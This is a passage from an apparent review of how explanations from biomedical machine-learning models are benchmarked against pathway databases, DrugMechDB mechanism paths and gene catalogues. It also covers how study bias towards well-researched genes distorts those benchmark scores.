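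Pathway boundaries also differ between databases. For example, KEGG's "Notch signaling pathway" and Reactome's "Signaling by NOTCH" include different genes. Mubeen, Hoyt and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Pathway Database Choice on Statistical Enrichment Analysis*, matched equivalent pathways by hand across KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways, a community-edited catalogue, and found that they gave disparate enrichment results on cancer data. *Pathway size matters* (Karp, Midford and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that the results were sensitive to how curators define pathways and how large they make them. An explainer's score may thus depend on which database the researcher used. Researchers usually use KEGG. Mubeen and colleagues counted 27,713 papers that mention it together with pathway enrichment, against 3,765 for Reactome. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment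 analysis* (2022) found that even most studies comparing enrichment methods used a single database.

A pathway's gene set includes both activators and inhibitors but doesn't record which are which, and a ranking by average absolute SHAP value also drops the sign of each gene's effect. Bora and colleagues found 82% fewer significant pathways when they pooled the genes whose expression rose with those whose expression fell than when they tested the two groups separately. The equivalent for an explainer would be to test the genes that push a prediction towards "tumour" separately from those that push it towards "healthy".

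Finally, a gene belongs to its pathway in the catalogue whatever the tissue, even if the cells under study never switch that pathway on.

### Target pathways

In the past, developers demonstrated enrichment methods on a few data sets, then looked for papers that supported whatever results they got. Nguyen and colleagues object that the literature contains some support for almost any result in a complex organism. The remedy is to specify the correct answer before running the method.

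Tarca and colleagues did this with 42 public data sets, which compare patients with controls for 19 diseases. The target for each disease was the gene set of the same name in KEGG or the commercial database Metacore. With colorectal cancer data, for example, a good method should rank KEGG's colorectal cancer pathway near the top. They ran 16 methods and recorded the target's p-value and its rank as a percentage of all the gene sets. A random ordering would give an average rank of about 50%. The median rank was 9.7% for the best method, PADOG, which Tarca and others had developed, and 51.5% for the worst.

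The design assumes only that the target pathway is relevant to the disease. Other pathways may matter as much or more, which limits what one can compute. For this reason, *Comparative study on gene set and pathway topology-based enrichment methods* (2015) reported no sensitivity or accuracy when it applied the design to 36 data sets.

Tarca and colleagues defend their choice of targets by noting that most of the methods ranked them better than chance. This is somewhat circular, since the same targets are then used to evaluate those methods. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* (2021) criticises a more extreme version, in which the pathways that two existing tools both rank highly are treated as the correct answers. Scoring against these pathways measures agreement between tools rather than truth.

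The comparison by Tarca and colleagues is persuasive because they also ran every method on 50 versions of each data set with shuffled labels. GAGE had given the targets some of the lowest p-values, with a median of 0.0024, but on shuffled data it declared 37.9% of gene sets significant at the 1% level. It found the targets because it called so many gene sets significant. Explainers need the same null control, which means retraining the model on shuffled labels, running the explainer again and checking whether the "right" pathway still appears.

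Nguyen and colleagues later repeated the test with 13 methods on 75 data sets, five for each of 15 diseases. No method achieved a median target rank within the top 20. The methods may be poor, or a pathway named after a disease may be a poor guide to what changes in patients' tissue, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. If an explainer does poorly on such a test, a third possible reason is that the model predicts the disease from something other than that pathway.

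### Knocked-out genes

Nguyen and colleagues therefore added 11 data sets from mice in which experimenters had disabled one gene. Here the cause of any change is known. Every pathway that contains the disabled gene counts as a positive and every other pathway as a negative, so they could calculate

sensitivity = positives found / all positives,

specificity = negatives correctly left out / all negatives.

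The best median accuracy was 0.91, but the best median sensitivity was only 0.2. Few pathways contain any given gene, so a method can be right most of the time by reporting almost no pathways. Nguyen and colleagues therefore put more weight on the AUROC, which reached a median of 0.80 for the best method.

They concede that disabling a gene disturbs most pathways to some degree. But they argue that a useful analysis should identify the pathways that contain the cause, and that any other definition would either include everything or need an arbitrary threshold. *PathwayKO* (2023), which describes software for this kind of test, acknowledges two ways the assumption can fail. A pathway that contains the disabled gene may be inactive in the tissue, and an affected pathway may not contain the gene. The second possibility is a serious problem for explainers of expression models, because the input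 to these models largely reflects downstream effects.

A recent variant uses simulation to avoid the ambiguity. *Simulated metabolic profiles reveal biases in pathway analysis methods* (2025) switched off whole pathways in a computer model of metabolism, calculated how the levels of small molecules would change, and tested whether enrichment analysis recovered the disabled pathway. For 66 of the knockouts, too few molecules changed for the hypergeometric approach to run. So even when the true cause is known, the data may contain too little evidence of it for any explanation to find. The ground truth is also only as good as the metabolic model.

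### Relevance rankings

Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, replaced the single target with a graded answer key. They started from MalaCards, a disease database that scores each gene's relevance by experimental evidence and by how often papers mention the gene and the disease together. A second tool combined the gene scores into a relevance score S for every KEGG pathway and every Gene Ontology process. If a method places gene set i at rank r(i) among N sets, its score is

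X = the sum over all sets of (1 − r(i)/N) × S(i),

which they divide by the score of a perfect ordering.

With four gene sets of relevance 10, 4, 0 and 0, the weights for the four ranks are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The perfect order scores 7.5 + 2 = 9.5. A method that ranks the set with relevance 4 first and the set with relevance 10 third scores 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. This is 58% of the optimum, only slightly above the 55% that a random order averages. Geistlinger and colleagues therefore compare each score with those of random rankings and of rankings obtained after shuffling the samples, which preserves the effect of overlapping gene sets.

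Their collection has 75 data sets on 42 diseases. PADOG again scored highest, but not significantly higher than the simple hypergeometric approach (p = 0.85), so a more detailed reference did not identify a clearly best method. The design assumes that how much has been published about a gene reflects its importance, which favours well-studied genes. Geistlinger and colleagues call their evaluation approximate, and note that 35 of the 42 diseases are cancers and that the rankings may not distinguish well between related diseases.

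Deciding in advance how relevant each pathway is to a disease keeps researchers from picking the convenient ones. Geistlinger and colleagues observe that papers often claim success if any of the top pathways has some link to the disease.

### Current practice

Recent work on explainers often counts enriched functions instead of comparing explanations with a reference. *Targeted Pathway Inference for Biological Knowledge Bases via Graph Learning and Explanation* (Kotoge, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to sort 301 KEGG pathway graphs into four broad classes, such as metabolism and human diseases. Its explainer extracts the part of each graph that drives the prediction, and the paper counts the Gene Ontology functions enriched among the genes in that part. The extracted parts averaged 14.77 enriched functions, compared with 5.29 for randomly sampled parts of the same graphs. The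 random baseline is essential for interpreting the result, because genes from the same KEGG pathway presumably have functions in common however they are chosen. The higher average shows that the selected genes share more annotated functions, but not that the explanations are correct, since nobody had specified which functions a correct explanation should contain.

*Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of models that combine at least two kinds of molecular data, such as gene expression and DNA methylation. It includes 70 studies from a literature search up to September 2026. In 59 of them, researchers trained a model to predict known subtypes.

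| Evidence about the explanation | Studies, out of 59 |
|---|---|
| Pathway enrichment or another check of biological plausibility | 25 |
| An explicit method for scoring features after training | 22 |
| Examination of the selected biology in an external data resource | 2 |
| A test of stability, fidelity or robustness | 1 |

More studies checked plausibility than used an explicit attribution method, so at least three ran the check on genes chosen in some other way. The last row is the most worrying because, as Pilodiya and colleagues note, explanations can change from one split of the data to the next even when the accuracy does not. If a retrained model yields a different top 100, the enrichment of the first list is weak evidence about the method that produced it. The reviewers counted only what the papers explicitly reported, so some teams may have run tests they left out. The review also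 covers only one disease and one type of model.

Sixty-two of the 70 studies used the same collection of tumours, from The Cancer Genome Atlas, so similar findings in several papers may reflect the same patients. External data would therefore be a stronger check than more enrichment analysis.

Fifty-seven of the studies predicted intrinsic subtypes of the kind assigned by PAM50, a test that sorts tumours by the expression of a fixed set of genes. All 57 used expression data as model input, and none reported removing the PAM50 genes or close substitutes for them. If an explainer ranks those genes highly, it may well be describing the model correctly, and the genes will look convincing when checked against any breast cancer catalogue. But the model may simply have reconstructed the formula that produced its labels.

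## Building reference explanations from drug targets and mechanisms

When an explanation is a path, such as a route through a knowledge graph from a drug to a disease, a list of genes is enough to check only part of it. Benchmarks compare these explanations with target annotations, which record that a drug acts on a certain protein, and with mechanism paths, which continue from that protein through the processes it affects to the disease.

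### Targets and mechanism paths

Bromocriptine treats Parkinson's disease by activating the dopamine receptors D2 and D3. An explanation of this treatment counts as correct under target annotations if it contains either receptor. This is easy to score, and DrugBank alone supplies thousands of such references. *Design and application of a knowledge network for automatic prioritization* (Mayers, Tu and colleagues, 2021) tested a repurposing model on known drug–target pairs and obtained a mean reciprocal rank of 0.525. This measure averages 1/rank of the correct answer, so a target in second place contributes 0.5.

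Such a test ignores the rest of the path. Bromocriptine also lowers the hormone prolactin through the D2 receptor, which is useful in other diseases. An explanation that ran from the D2 receptor through prolactin to Parkinson's disease would still get a perfect score. An explainer can also score well by guessing. If the graph connects a drug to four proteins and one is the annotated target, an explainer that picks its first step at random will be right a quarter of the time.

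A mechanism path can show that an explanation goes wrong at prolactin, but only if the benchmark uses the whole path. *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks* describes question sets built from DrugMechDB, a database of mechanism paths. When the answer is a gene, the scoring accepts only an exact match with its name, ignoring capitalization, so it again tests a single entity rather than the path.

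### How curators write a DrugMechDB path

Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues (2023) built DrugMechDB because developers of drug repurposing methods had no gold standard for the mechanisms their models proposed. They took drug-disease pairs from DrugCentral, a public drug compendium. According to the project's code repository, they drew half at random from the full set and half from a pool of less common diseases, to vary the targets.

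For each drug-disease pair, the curators read a prose account of how the drug works, usually in the drug databases DrugBank or Inxight Drugs. They also used review articles, Reactome, the Gene Ontology and Wikipedia articles whose references they had checked. They excluded papers reporting new experiments, to keep only well-established knowledge. They then rewrote the prose as a directed graph from the drug to the disease, with the steps in causal order and a standard identifier for each concept, leaving out details that added little and merging runs of related concepts into one.

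The record for bromocriptine shows how much judgement it takes to build a reference explanation. It goes from the drug to two receptors, dopamine, the dopamine-producing cell groups, the substantia nigra (a brain region), the nerve tract that starts there, and finally Parkinson's disease. Three of these nodes are anatomical. The record places dopamine after the receptors, although bromocriptine activates them directly, in dopamine's place. An explainer that returned "bromocriptine, D2 receptor, control of movement, Parkinson's disease" would give a fair account of the treatment but share only one of the record's six intermediate nodes.

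The 2023 release covers 4,583 indications (pairs of a drug and a disease it treats), with 1,580 drugs and 744 diseases. It contains 32,249 relationships, which form 5,666 paths. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, 2025) notes that the labels on these relationships have no formal definitions. A benchmark that required the labels to match would therefore partly test word choice.

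Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues checked their work against MechRepoNet, the larger graph that Mayers and colleagues had built from 18 data sources. It contained 28.7% of DrugMechDB's 10,184 distinct associations, but the share varied greatly by type:

| Type of association | Share also in MechRepoNet |
|---|---|
| Drug to protein | 60.8% |
| Biological process to disease | 56.5% |
| Protein to biological process | 40.2% |
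| Protein to protein | 2.2% |
| Biological process to biological process | 0.4% |

They attribute the last figure to gaps in MechRepoNet, which is plausible, but it also means that the middle of a path, which a target annotation lacks, rests largely on the curators' reading of a text. Even the higher figures are not fully independent evidence, because Mayers and colleagues designed MechRepoNet around 123 early DrugMechDB paths.

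### Drugs with more than one mechanism

A path in DrugMechDB can branch to represent several targets, as it does for bromocriptine, but most records are a single sequence of steps, according to the database's *Curation Guide*. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues warn that the literature may describe several possible mechanisms for the same treatment.

An experiment by Mohan and Karaletsos shows how much can depend on this. They told language models that one link in a drug's mechanism had stopped working in certain patients, and asked whether the drug would still help. They chose links that every path in the DrugMechDB record passes through, so the expected answer was that the drug would be fully blocked. When the broken link was in the interior of the path, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gave this answer only 15% of the time. Many of its wrong answers were that the drug would be partially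 blocked. In at least one of these, the model named another route to the disease that a web search confirmed, but others were illogical. Accepting "partially blocked" as correct raised o3's score to 85%, and Mohan and Karaletsos put the true figure between the two.

Knowledge graphs make the problem worse because they contain many paths between a drug and a disease. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) presents an explainer that found an average of 12 relevant paths per drug–disease pair in the graph Hetionet. An evaluation using a reference with one path would reject at least 11 of them on average, though the paths are relevant only by the explainer's own criteria and are not confirmed mechanisms.

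Some mechanisms are also in dispute. Researchers still disagree about how metformin, the most common diabetes drug, lowers blood sugar. A benchmark can accept every serious candidate mechanism and score an explanation against the closest one, but each added mechanism makes a match by chance more likely. It can leave such drugs out, but then it tests explainers only on mechanisms that are already clear. If it accepts only one mechanism, it penalises explainers that find another.

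### What is lost in mapping to another graph

An explainer can only return paths that exist in its own knowledge graph, so researchers have to translate DrugMechDB into that graph's nodes and edges. *PrimeKG Pathfinding Algorithm Benchmark Laboratory*, a project page, reports mapping DrugMechDB to PrimeKG, a graph with more than 8.1 million edges. Only 343 of the 5,666 DrugMechDB paths could be mapped, and the final benchmark has 150 paths with at least four nodes.

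*KGML-xDTD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) matched an earlier release to a graph of 18 million edges. They attribute their losses to gaps in the graph, imperfect name matching, and drugs and diseases with no path between them. Their method also returns only three-step paths. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* (Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández, 2026) used the NeDRex graph and kept only records with at most four nodes.

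| Study | Starting material | Used in the test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrimeKG Pathfinding Algorithm Benchmark Laboratory* | 5,666 paths | 150 | 2.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | 3,327 drug–disease pairs | 472 | 14.2% |
| Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues | 4,846 records | 82 | 1.7% |

All three use DrugMechDB, but the PrimeKG benchmark excludes paths with fewer than four nodes and the NeDRex benchmark excludes records with more than four, so scores from those two are hardly comparable.

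The PrimeKG page proposes two scores to separate the explainer's mistakes from the graph's gaps. A quality score measures how much of the predicted path matches the part of the mechanism that could be mapped, and a coverage score measures how much of the original mechanism the graph contains. Suppose a reference path has six nodes, four of which are in the graph, and the explainer returns a four-node path that includes three of those four. The quality score is 3/4 and the coverage score is 4/6. Without the coverage score, a reader might blame the explainer for finding only three of the six nodes, even though two were missing from the graph.

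Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues also edited the reference paths to fit their graph. DrugMechDB often links a protein directly to a disease, whereas NeDRex links them through a gene, so the team inserted gene nodes by hand. They also removed some anatomical structures and biological processes that NeDRex could not represent. The edits are sensible, but removing some of the steps between the protein and the disease brings the reference closer to a target annotation.

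Their explainer runs the trained network on one candidate path at a time and prefers the path that gives the drug–disease link the highest score, which is in effect a retention test. The top path matched the edited reference in 52% of the 82 cases. A faster version, which removes highly connected nodes and groups similar paths, reached 71%, but on only 62 cases. The original version, run as a control, scored 70% on the same 62. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from dropping harder cases, although Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues attribute it to better ranking.

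For new predictions, the same explainer returned several arguments by analogy. For example, it supported lumefantrine for malaria by a molecular target that the drug shares with an approved drug. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* likewise reports many paths in PrimeKG that consist only of drugs and the diseases they treat. A link predictor may well rely on such analogies, and if it does, an explainer should report them. But they cannot match a DrugMechDB path, which traces how one drug acts in the body.

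### How TESSERA searches for a mechanism

Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi (2026) scored paths in more detail in *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs*. Their system, TESSERA, takes a drug and a disease the drug is known to treat and assembles a graph of paths between them. TESSERA does not explain a trained link predictor, so comparing its paths with DrugMechDB measures only their agreement with known biology, not their faithfulness to a model's prediction.

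TESSERA starts at the drug and explores one step at a time. At each node it chooses the step a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average rating of the partial paths that the search has reached through that step. P(a) is the probability that the language model GPT-4.1 assigns to the step in advance, N(a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term favours steps that have a high P(a) but have rarely been tried. When the search reaches a new node, a language model rates the path so far by comparing it with competing paths, and this rating updates Q for every step on the path. The explanation includes every path that reaches the disease.

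Jakhar and colleagues ran this on 15 drug–disease pairs, chosen to cover different kinds of drug and disease. They repeated each search with three language models as the rater (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B), for a total of 45 runs. They built the search graph by merging the DrugMechDB reference paths into a network of 5,128 nodes and 10,064 edges, so every correct path was available to the search and a low score could not be due to gaps in the graph.

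### Scoring a path: benazepril and hypertension

Their measures all have a precision, the share of the prediction that agrees with the reference, and a recall, the share of the reference that the prediction recovers. They differ in what they count:

- Node overlap counts shared nodes, in any order.
- Edge overlap counts shared edges. With a tolerance of h hops, a predicted edge from u to v is also correct if the reference leads from u to v in at most h steps, and the same rule applies in reverse for recall.
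- Reachability looks at each ordered pair of reference nodes and asks whether one leads to the other, by any route.
- Exact path agreement counts complete paths from drug to disease that match the reference node for node.

Benazepril, a drug for high blood pressure, is an example of how much the reference explanation and TESSERA's prediction can differ. The body converts benazepril to benazeprilat, which inhibits the enzyme ACE and so lowers the level of the hormone angiotensin II. Both explanations include these steps. The reference then continues through sodium absorption in the kidney and water retention to "hypertensive disorder", while TESSERA's prediction reaches the same endpoint through aldosterone secretion and a node called "hypertension".

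The two continuations are compatible. Angiotensin II stimulates the release of aldosterone, which makes the kidney retain sodium and water, and the extra fluid raises blood pressure. The reference and the prediction include different steps of this sequence, and the extra "hypertension" node is nearly a synonym for the disease.

Reduced to a single chain each, the reference and the prediction both have seven nodes and six edges. They share five nodes, which gives a node precision and recall of 5/7, or 0.71. Two of the five are the drug and the disease, which any prediction would contain. Three of the six edges match. A tolerance of two hops doesn't help, because it only allows for skipped steps, and TESSERA's chain has different steps. The reference chain has 21 ordered pairs of nodes in which the first leads to the second. The prediction reproduces 10 of them and adds no false ones, so reachability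 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.48. The exact path score is zero, as it would be for a path through the narrowing of blood vessels, another well-known effect of angiotensin II.

| Measure | Benazepril: precision | Benazepril: recall | All 45 runs: precision | All 45 runs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node overlap | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Edge overlap, exact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
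| Edge overlap, two hops | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Reachability | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Exact paths, curated nodes only | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Exact paths, all predictions | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The benazepril columns give the values for the simplified chains. As Jakhar and colleagues describe the measures, none depends on edge type. A path in which benazeprilat activated ACE would score no lower at that step than one in which it inhibited ACE, although it would describe a drug that raises blood pressure.

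### Two values for exact-path precision

The last two rows of the table differ only in which predicted paths they count. The figure of 0.84 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.95) covers only paths that stay within the reference nodes for that drug and disease, while the figure of 0.27 (0.18 to 0.37) also includes paths that pass through other nodes. Both rows have the same number of exact matches, so of every 100 predicted paths of a comparable length, about 32 stay within the reference nodes, and 27 of those match the reference. The other 68 count as wrong in the lower figure and are excluded from the higher one.

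The search graph merges DrugMechDB records, so every edge in those 68 paths comes from a record that a curator wrote for some drug. The aldosterone step that lost benazepril its score must therefore be in another treatment's record. Curation makes outright errors less likely, but the paths can still be wrong, because two edges that hold in different tissues can join into a route that exists in neither.

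Jakhar and colleagues read the 15 graphs that GPT-4.1 had rated. They found that TESSERA had added signalling or regulatory detail in 12 and inserted a symptom or other observable state in nine, always with the right direction of effect. This supports the view that many of the mismatches are valid alternatives. But they were judging their own system's output, and they knew which system had produced it.

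It is hard to judge how impressive 0.84 is. The average node in the merged graph has only two outgoing edges, so even an unguided search would often follow a curated path. Jakhar and colleagues ran versions without the language models' guidance on a second, much denser graph, where they had language models grade the output, but they give no such baseline for the DrugMechDB graph. The intervals treat the 45 runs as independent, but the runs cover only 15 pairs, each repeated three times, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

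Mohan and Karaletsos took a more tolerant approach, asking the language model GPT-4o for the mechanisms of 1,000 DrugMechDB pairs. On average, 37% of the intermediate nodes it returned matched the reference, yet 90% of the connections between matched nodes ran in the right direction. When the prompt also named the entities next to the disease in the reference, the share of other nodes that matched rose to 51%. Mohan and Karaletsos think these entities hinted at which version of the mechanism they wanted. If so, many of the original mismatches were different descriptions of the same mechanism. The directional score is lenient, though, because the drug and the disease always match, and when few other nodes do, there are few connections to get wrong.

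### KGML-xDTD: finding the reference among thousands of paths

In 2023, Ma and colleagues used DrugMechDB to test how their system, KGML-xDTD, ranks paths between drugs and diseases. One module of the system predicts whether a drug treats a disease, and another looks for paths between them. For each drug–disease pair, they ranked every three-step path in the graph. They counted a path as correct if all four of its nodes appeared in the DrugMechDB record, and if several paths were correct, they used the best rank.

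| | KGML-xDTD | Without demonstration paths |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile rank | 94.7% | 73.0% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.109 | 0.015 |
| Correct path in first place | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Correct path in the top 10 | 19.3% | 1.7% |
| Correct path in the top 500 | 84.9% | 40.3% |

The first and third rows describe the same ranking, although the first looks excellent and the third looks poor. Ma and colleagues mention a pair with 3,320 candidate paths, for which the 94.7th percentile is about rank 176, much further down the list than a biologist would read. Some of the paths ranked above the reference may also be valid, as the benazepril example suggests. The test set is also small. All the reported shares fit a set of 119 pairs, which would mean the correct path came first for seven pairs with the full system and for one without demonstration paths.

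Ma and colleagues extracted 396,705 demonstration paths from the graph as examples for the path-finding module to imitate. They used known drug targets from DrugBank and another source, and how often papers mention two concepts together. Imitating these examples produces paths more like those in DrugMechDB, whose curators also worked largely from DrugBank. This similarity does not show that the paths explain the predictions, because the predicting module never receives a path. It is a random forest that works from numerical summaries of the drug and the disease, and its only role in path-finding is to supply a reward when the path-finding module reaches a disease.

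### DBR-X: do faithfulness and agreement coincide?

DBR-X allows a more direct comparison because its developers tested both properties. *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and bases its predictions on similar cases. For a given drug, DBR-X finds 15 others with similar kinds of connections, notes the types of path that link them to the diseases they treat, and collects matching paths from the given drug. A graph neural network then predicts a disease from the smaller graph these paths form. To explain the prediction, DBR-X learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge. The weights must preserve the network's representation of the disease while favouring edges that form good paths.

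To measure biological agreement, Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues counted edges from DrugMechDB paths as correct and all others as wrong. They compared DBR-X with three other explainers (PaGE-Link, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer), all on the same kind of reduced graph. DBR-X had the highest AUROC, though on only 20 samples. It also recovered nearly twice as many reference edges as the others at every cut-off and eventually found them all, while the others levelled off at 35 to 40%.

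Faithfulness tests deleted the edges with the highest weights, or kept only those edges, and measured how far the network's representation of the disease moved. Deleting DBR-X's top edges changed that representation sharply, and keeping only those edges largely preserved it. PaGE-Link came a close second on both tests, with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer well behind. A stability test added random edges to the graph and recomputed the explanations. The correlation between old and new weights was about 0.85 for DBR-X and 0.75 for PaGE-Link.

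PaGE-Link was almost as faithful as DBR-X but recovered only about half as many DrugMechDB edges. The likely reason is that DBR-X favours paths through nodes with a moderate number of connections, a preference that Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues themselves credit for the higher AUROC. They argue that very well-connected nodes tend to be unspecific and poorly connected ones may be noise. This is a reasonable assumption about biology, but DBR-X applies it regardless of what the network has learned, so it can raise agreement with DrugMechDB without making the explanation more faithful. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues also used the DrugMechDB score to compare different strengths of this preference. If they chose the final setting that way, part of DBR-X's lead comes from tuning on the same reference used to test it.

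## Incomplete catalogues and the bias towards well-studied genes

A benchmark that scores explanations against a catalogue counts every unlisted gene as an error. But a gene may be unlisted because nobody has studied it, or because curators have not reached the relevant paper. Reactome's reactions, for example, leave out more than 8,800 human proteins, so a benchmark based on them gives an explainer no credit for ranking any of those proteins highly, however important they are. Whether these gaps distort a comparison between explainers depends on which genes are missing.

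### If the gaps are random

Coverage, written c, is the share of the truly relevant genes that the catalogue contains. Suppose an explainer returns k genes, t of which are relevant, so that its true precision is p = t/k. Suppose also that every relevant gene has the same chance c of being in the catalogue and that the catalogue has no false entries. On average, c × t of the returned genes will be on the list, so

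observed precision = c × t / k = c × p.

At 40% coverage, an explainer with a true precision of 90% scores 36%, and one with a true precision of 60% scores 24%. Both scores are far too low, but the better explainer still scores higher because gaps in the catalogue reduce both scores by the same factor. Recall and fold enrichment are right on average without a correction, since the effect of the gaps cancels out in each ratio.

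The worse explainer can still score higher by chance. If the catalogue contains 40 of the 100 relevant genes and the two explainers return 50 genes each with no overlap, this will happen about 6% of the time.

### If the gaps follow the literature

Now suppose 40 of the 100 relevant genes are well studied, and the catalogue lists 32 of them. The other 60 are little studied, and the catalogue lists eight of those. Overall coverage is still 40%. Explainer A returns 50 genes, 45 of them relevant and drawn from the two groups in proportion to their size. Explainer B also returns 50 genes, 30 of them relevant and all 30 well studied.

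| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant genes returned | 45 | 30 |
| True precision | 90% | 60% |
| Well-studied hits on the list (average) | 14.4 | 24 |
| Little-studied hits on the list (average) | 3.6 | 0 |
| Observed precision | 36% | 48% |

B, the worse explainer, now has the higher observed precision. Observed precision is true precision multiplied by the share of an explainer's correct genes that are listed, which is 40% for A and 80% for B. A's true precision is 1.5 times B's, but B's correct genes are twice as likely to be listed. Recall also ranks them wrongly, because B recovers 60% of the listed genes and A only 45%.

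A larger catalogue could make this worse. If curators added the eight missing well-studied genes and nothing else, B's score would rise to 60% but A's only to about 43%.

### How unequal the attention is

Real catalogues look much more like the second case. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured the imbalance with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every gene has the same number of entries and approaches 1 if a single gene has them all. The coefficient for human genes in the Gene Ontology rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, even though the number of annotated genes nearly doubled. It was 0.33 for Reactome's pathways and 0.70 for the drug–gene links in DrugBank, though some of DrugBank's inequality must arise because drugs can reach some proteins more easily than others.

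More recent figures show little improvement. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, counted only experimental annotations and found coefficients that stayed between 0.4 and 0.65 from 2013 to 2022, depending on the measure. The coefficient for publications fell only from 0.87 to 0.85 over the same period. The attention a protein had received by 2013 predicted how much more it would get in the following years, with a rank correlation of 0.94. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* reports that the gene TGFB1 belongs to more than 1,000 Gene Ontology gene sets, while 611 protein-coding genes belong to none.

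Much of this bias comes from which genes researchers studied first. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that the 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. How easy a gene is to study also matters. Fifteen properties of a gene, such as its length and how much RNA and protein it produces, predicted its number of publications with a rank correlation of about 0.6.

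Haynes and colleagues describe how the bias towards well-studied genes sustains itself. A laboratory obtains a long list of genes from an experiment, runs an enrichment analysis, and follows up the genes that already have annotations, which then acquire more. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* also finds that little-studied genes are lost after the experiment. They are frequent hits in genome-wide experiments, but researchers drop them when they write up the results.

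The imbalance carries over into benchmarks. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* counted the publications on each gene in several curated disease-gene lists and found almost no genes with fewer than 15. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer* (Maertens, Tran and colleagues, 2020) found that a substantial number of genes implicated in cancer are poorly studied, and concluded that these genes are not missing at random. This rules out the simple model in which genes are missing at random and the effect of incomplete coverage cancels out.

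### A single ranking that fits most diseases

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, showed that this imbalance alone can produce high scores. They ranked human genes in a single list, roughly by how many Gene Ontology groups each belongs to, and used it to predict the members of 10,127 groups, with an average AUROC of 0.90. They note that this is circular because they built the list from those same groups.

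The same list averaged 0.76 across 4,069 sets of disease genes from OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. It did better than GeneMANIA, an algorithm that makes a separate prediction for each disease from protein interactions, on Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and autism. An explainer that always returned this list, whatever the model, would therefore appear to work on a typical disease benchmark.

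Such a list does less well on measures that reward correct answers at the very top of the ranking. For Gene Ontology groups, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.037 for a fixed list and 0.10 for GeneMANIA. But Gillis and Pavlidis warn that one lucky guess about a heavily annotated gene can dominate that measure.

They also tested ranking genes by degree, the number of connections a gene has in a network. Using protein interactions, degree alone reached an AUROC of 0.63 on Gene Ontology groups, compared with 0.70 for GeneMANIA. Degree therefore matched 0.13 of GeneMANIA's 0.20 improvement over chance (0.50) without using information about which proteins interact with which.

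A lower score can therefore be better evidence that the interactions matter. For each of two gene groups, Gillis and Pavlidis generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its degree, then reran the prediction. One group scored 0.67 on the real network, which the random networks almost never matched (p < 0.001). The other scored 0.78, but random networks came close to that fairly often (p ≈ 0.035).

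### Why well-studied proteins have more partners

A protein's degree depends partly on what researchers chose to test. In a common type of experiment, researchers use one protein as "bait" and record which other proteins bind to it. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* (Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro, 2015) found a correlation of 0.52 between the number of studies that had used a protein as bait and its number of known partners.

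They then re-examined the common claim that cancer proteins have unusually many partners. Without correction, the difference was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). They drew 10,000 comparison sets, replacing each cancer protein with a non-cancer protein that had served as bait about equally often. The cancer proteins still had more partners on average, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.0626). The difference in medians remained significant, as did the excess for some blood cancers. Study bias therefore explains much of the original difference, though probably not all of it.

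Testing some proteins more often than others could in principle create apparent hubs, or highly connected proteins, even if no proteins truly interacted. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) simulated 16,777 proteins with no true interactions and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,700, so each use of a protein as bait yields about ten false partners. The simulation used real bait counts, which are very unequal, so a few proteins became hubs and the distribution of degrees had the same general shape as in observed networks. Real proteins do interact, but the shape of the observed network is weak evidence about the shape of the true one.

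Blumenthal and colleagues also found that, in the combined data from 41,862 studies, the 50 largest hubs were strongly enriched for cancer genes. When they counted only how often a protein turned up as a partner of other baits, the top 50 were instead enriched for chaperones, which help other proteins fold and so would be expected to bind many of them. Two further corrections left no significant link between hubs and disease. The corrections do not all identify the same proteins as the true hubs, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove any of them removes all the bias.

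### Disease modules on rewired networks

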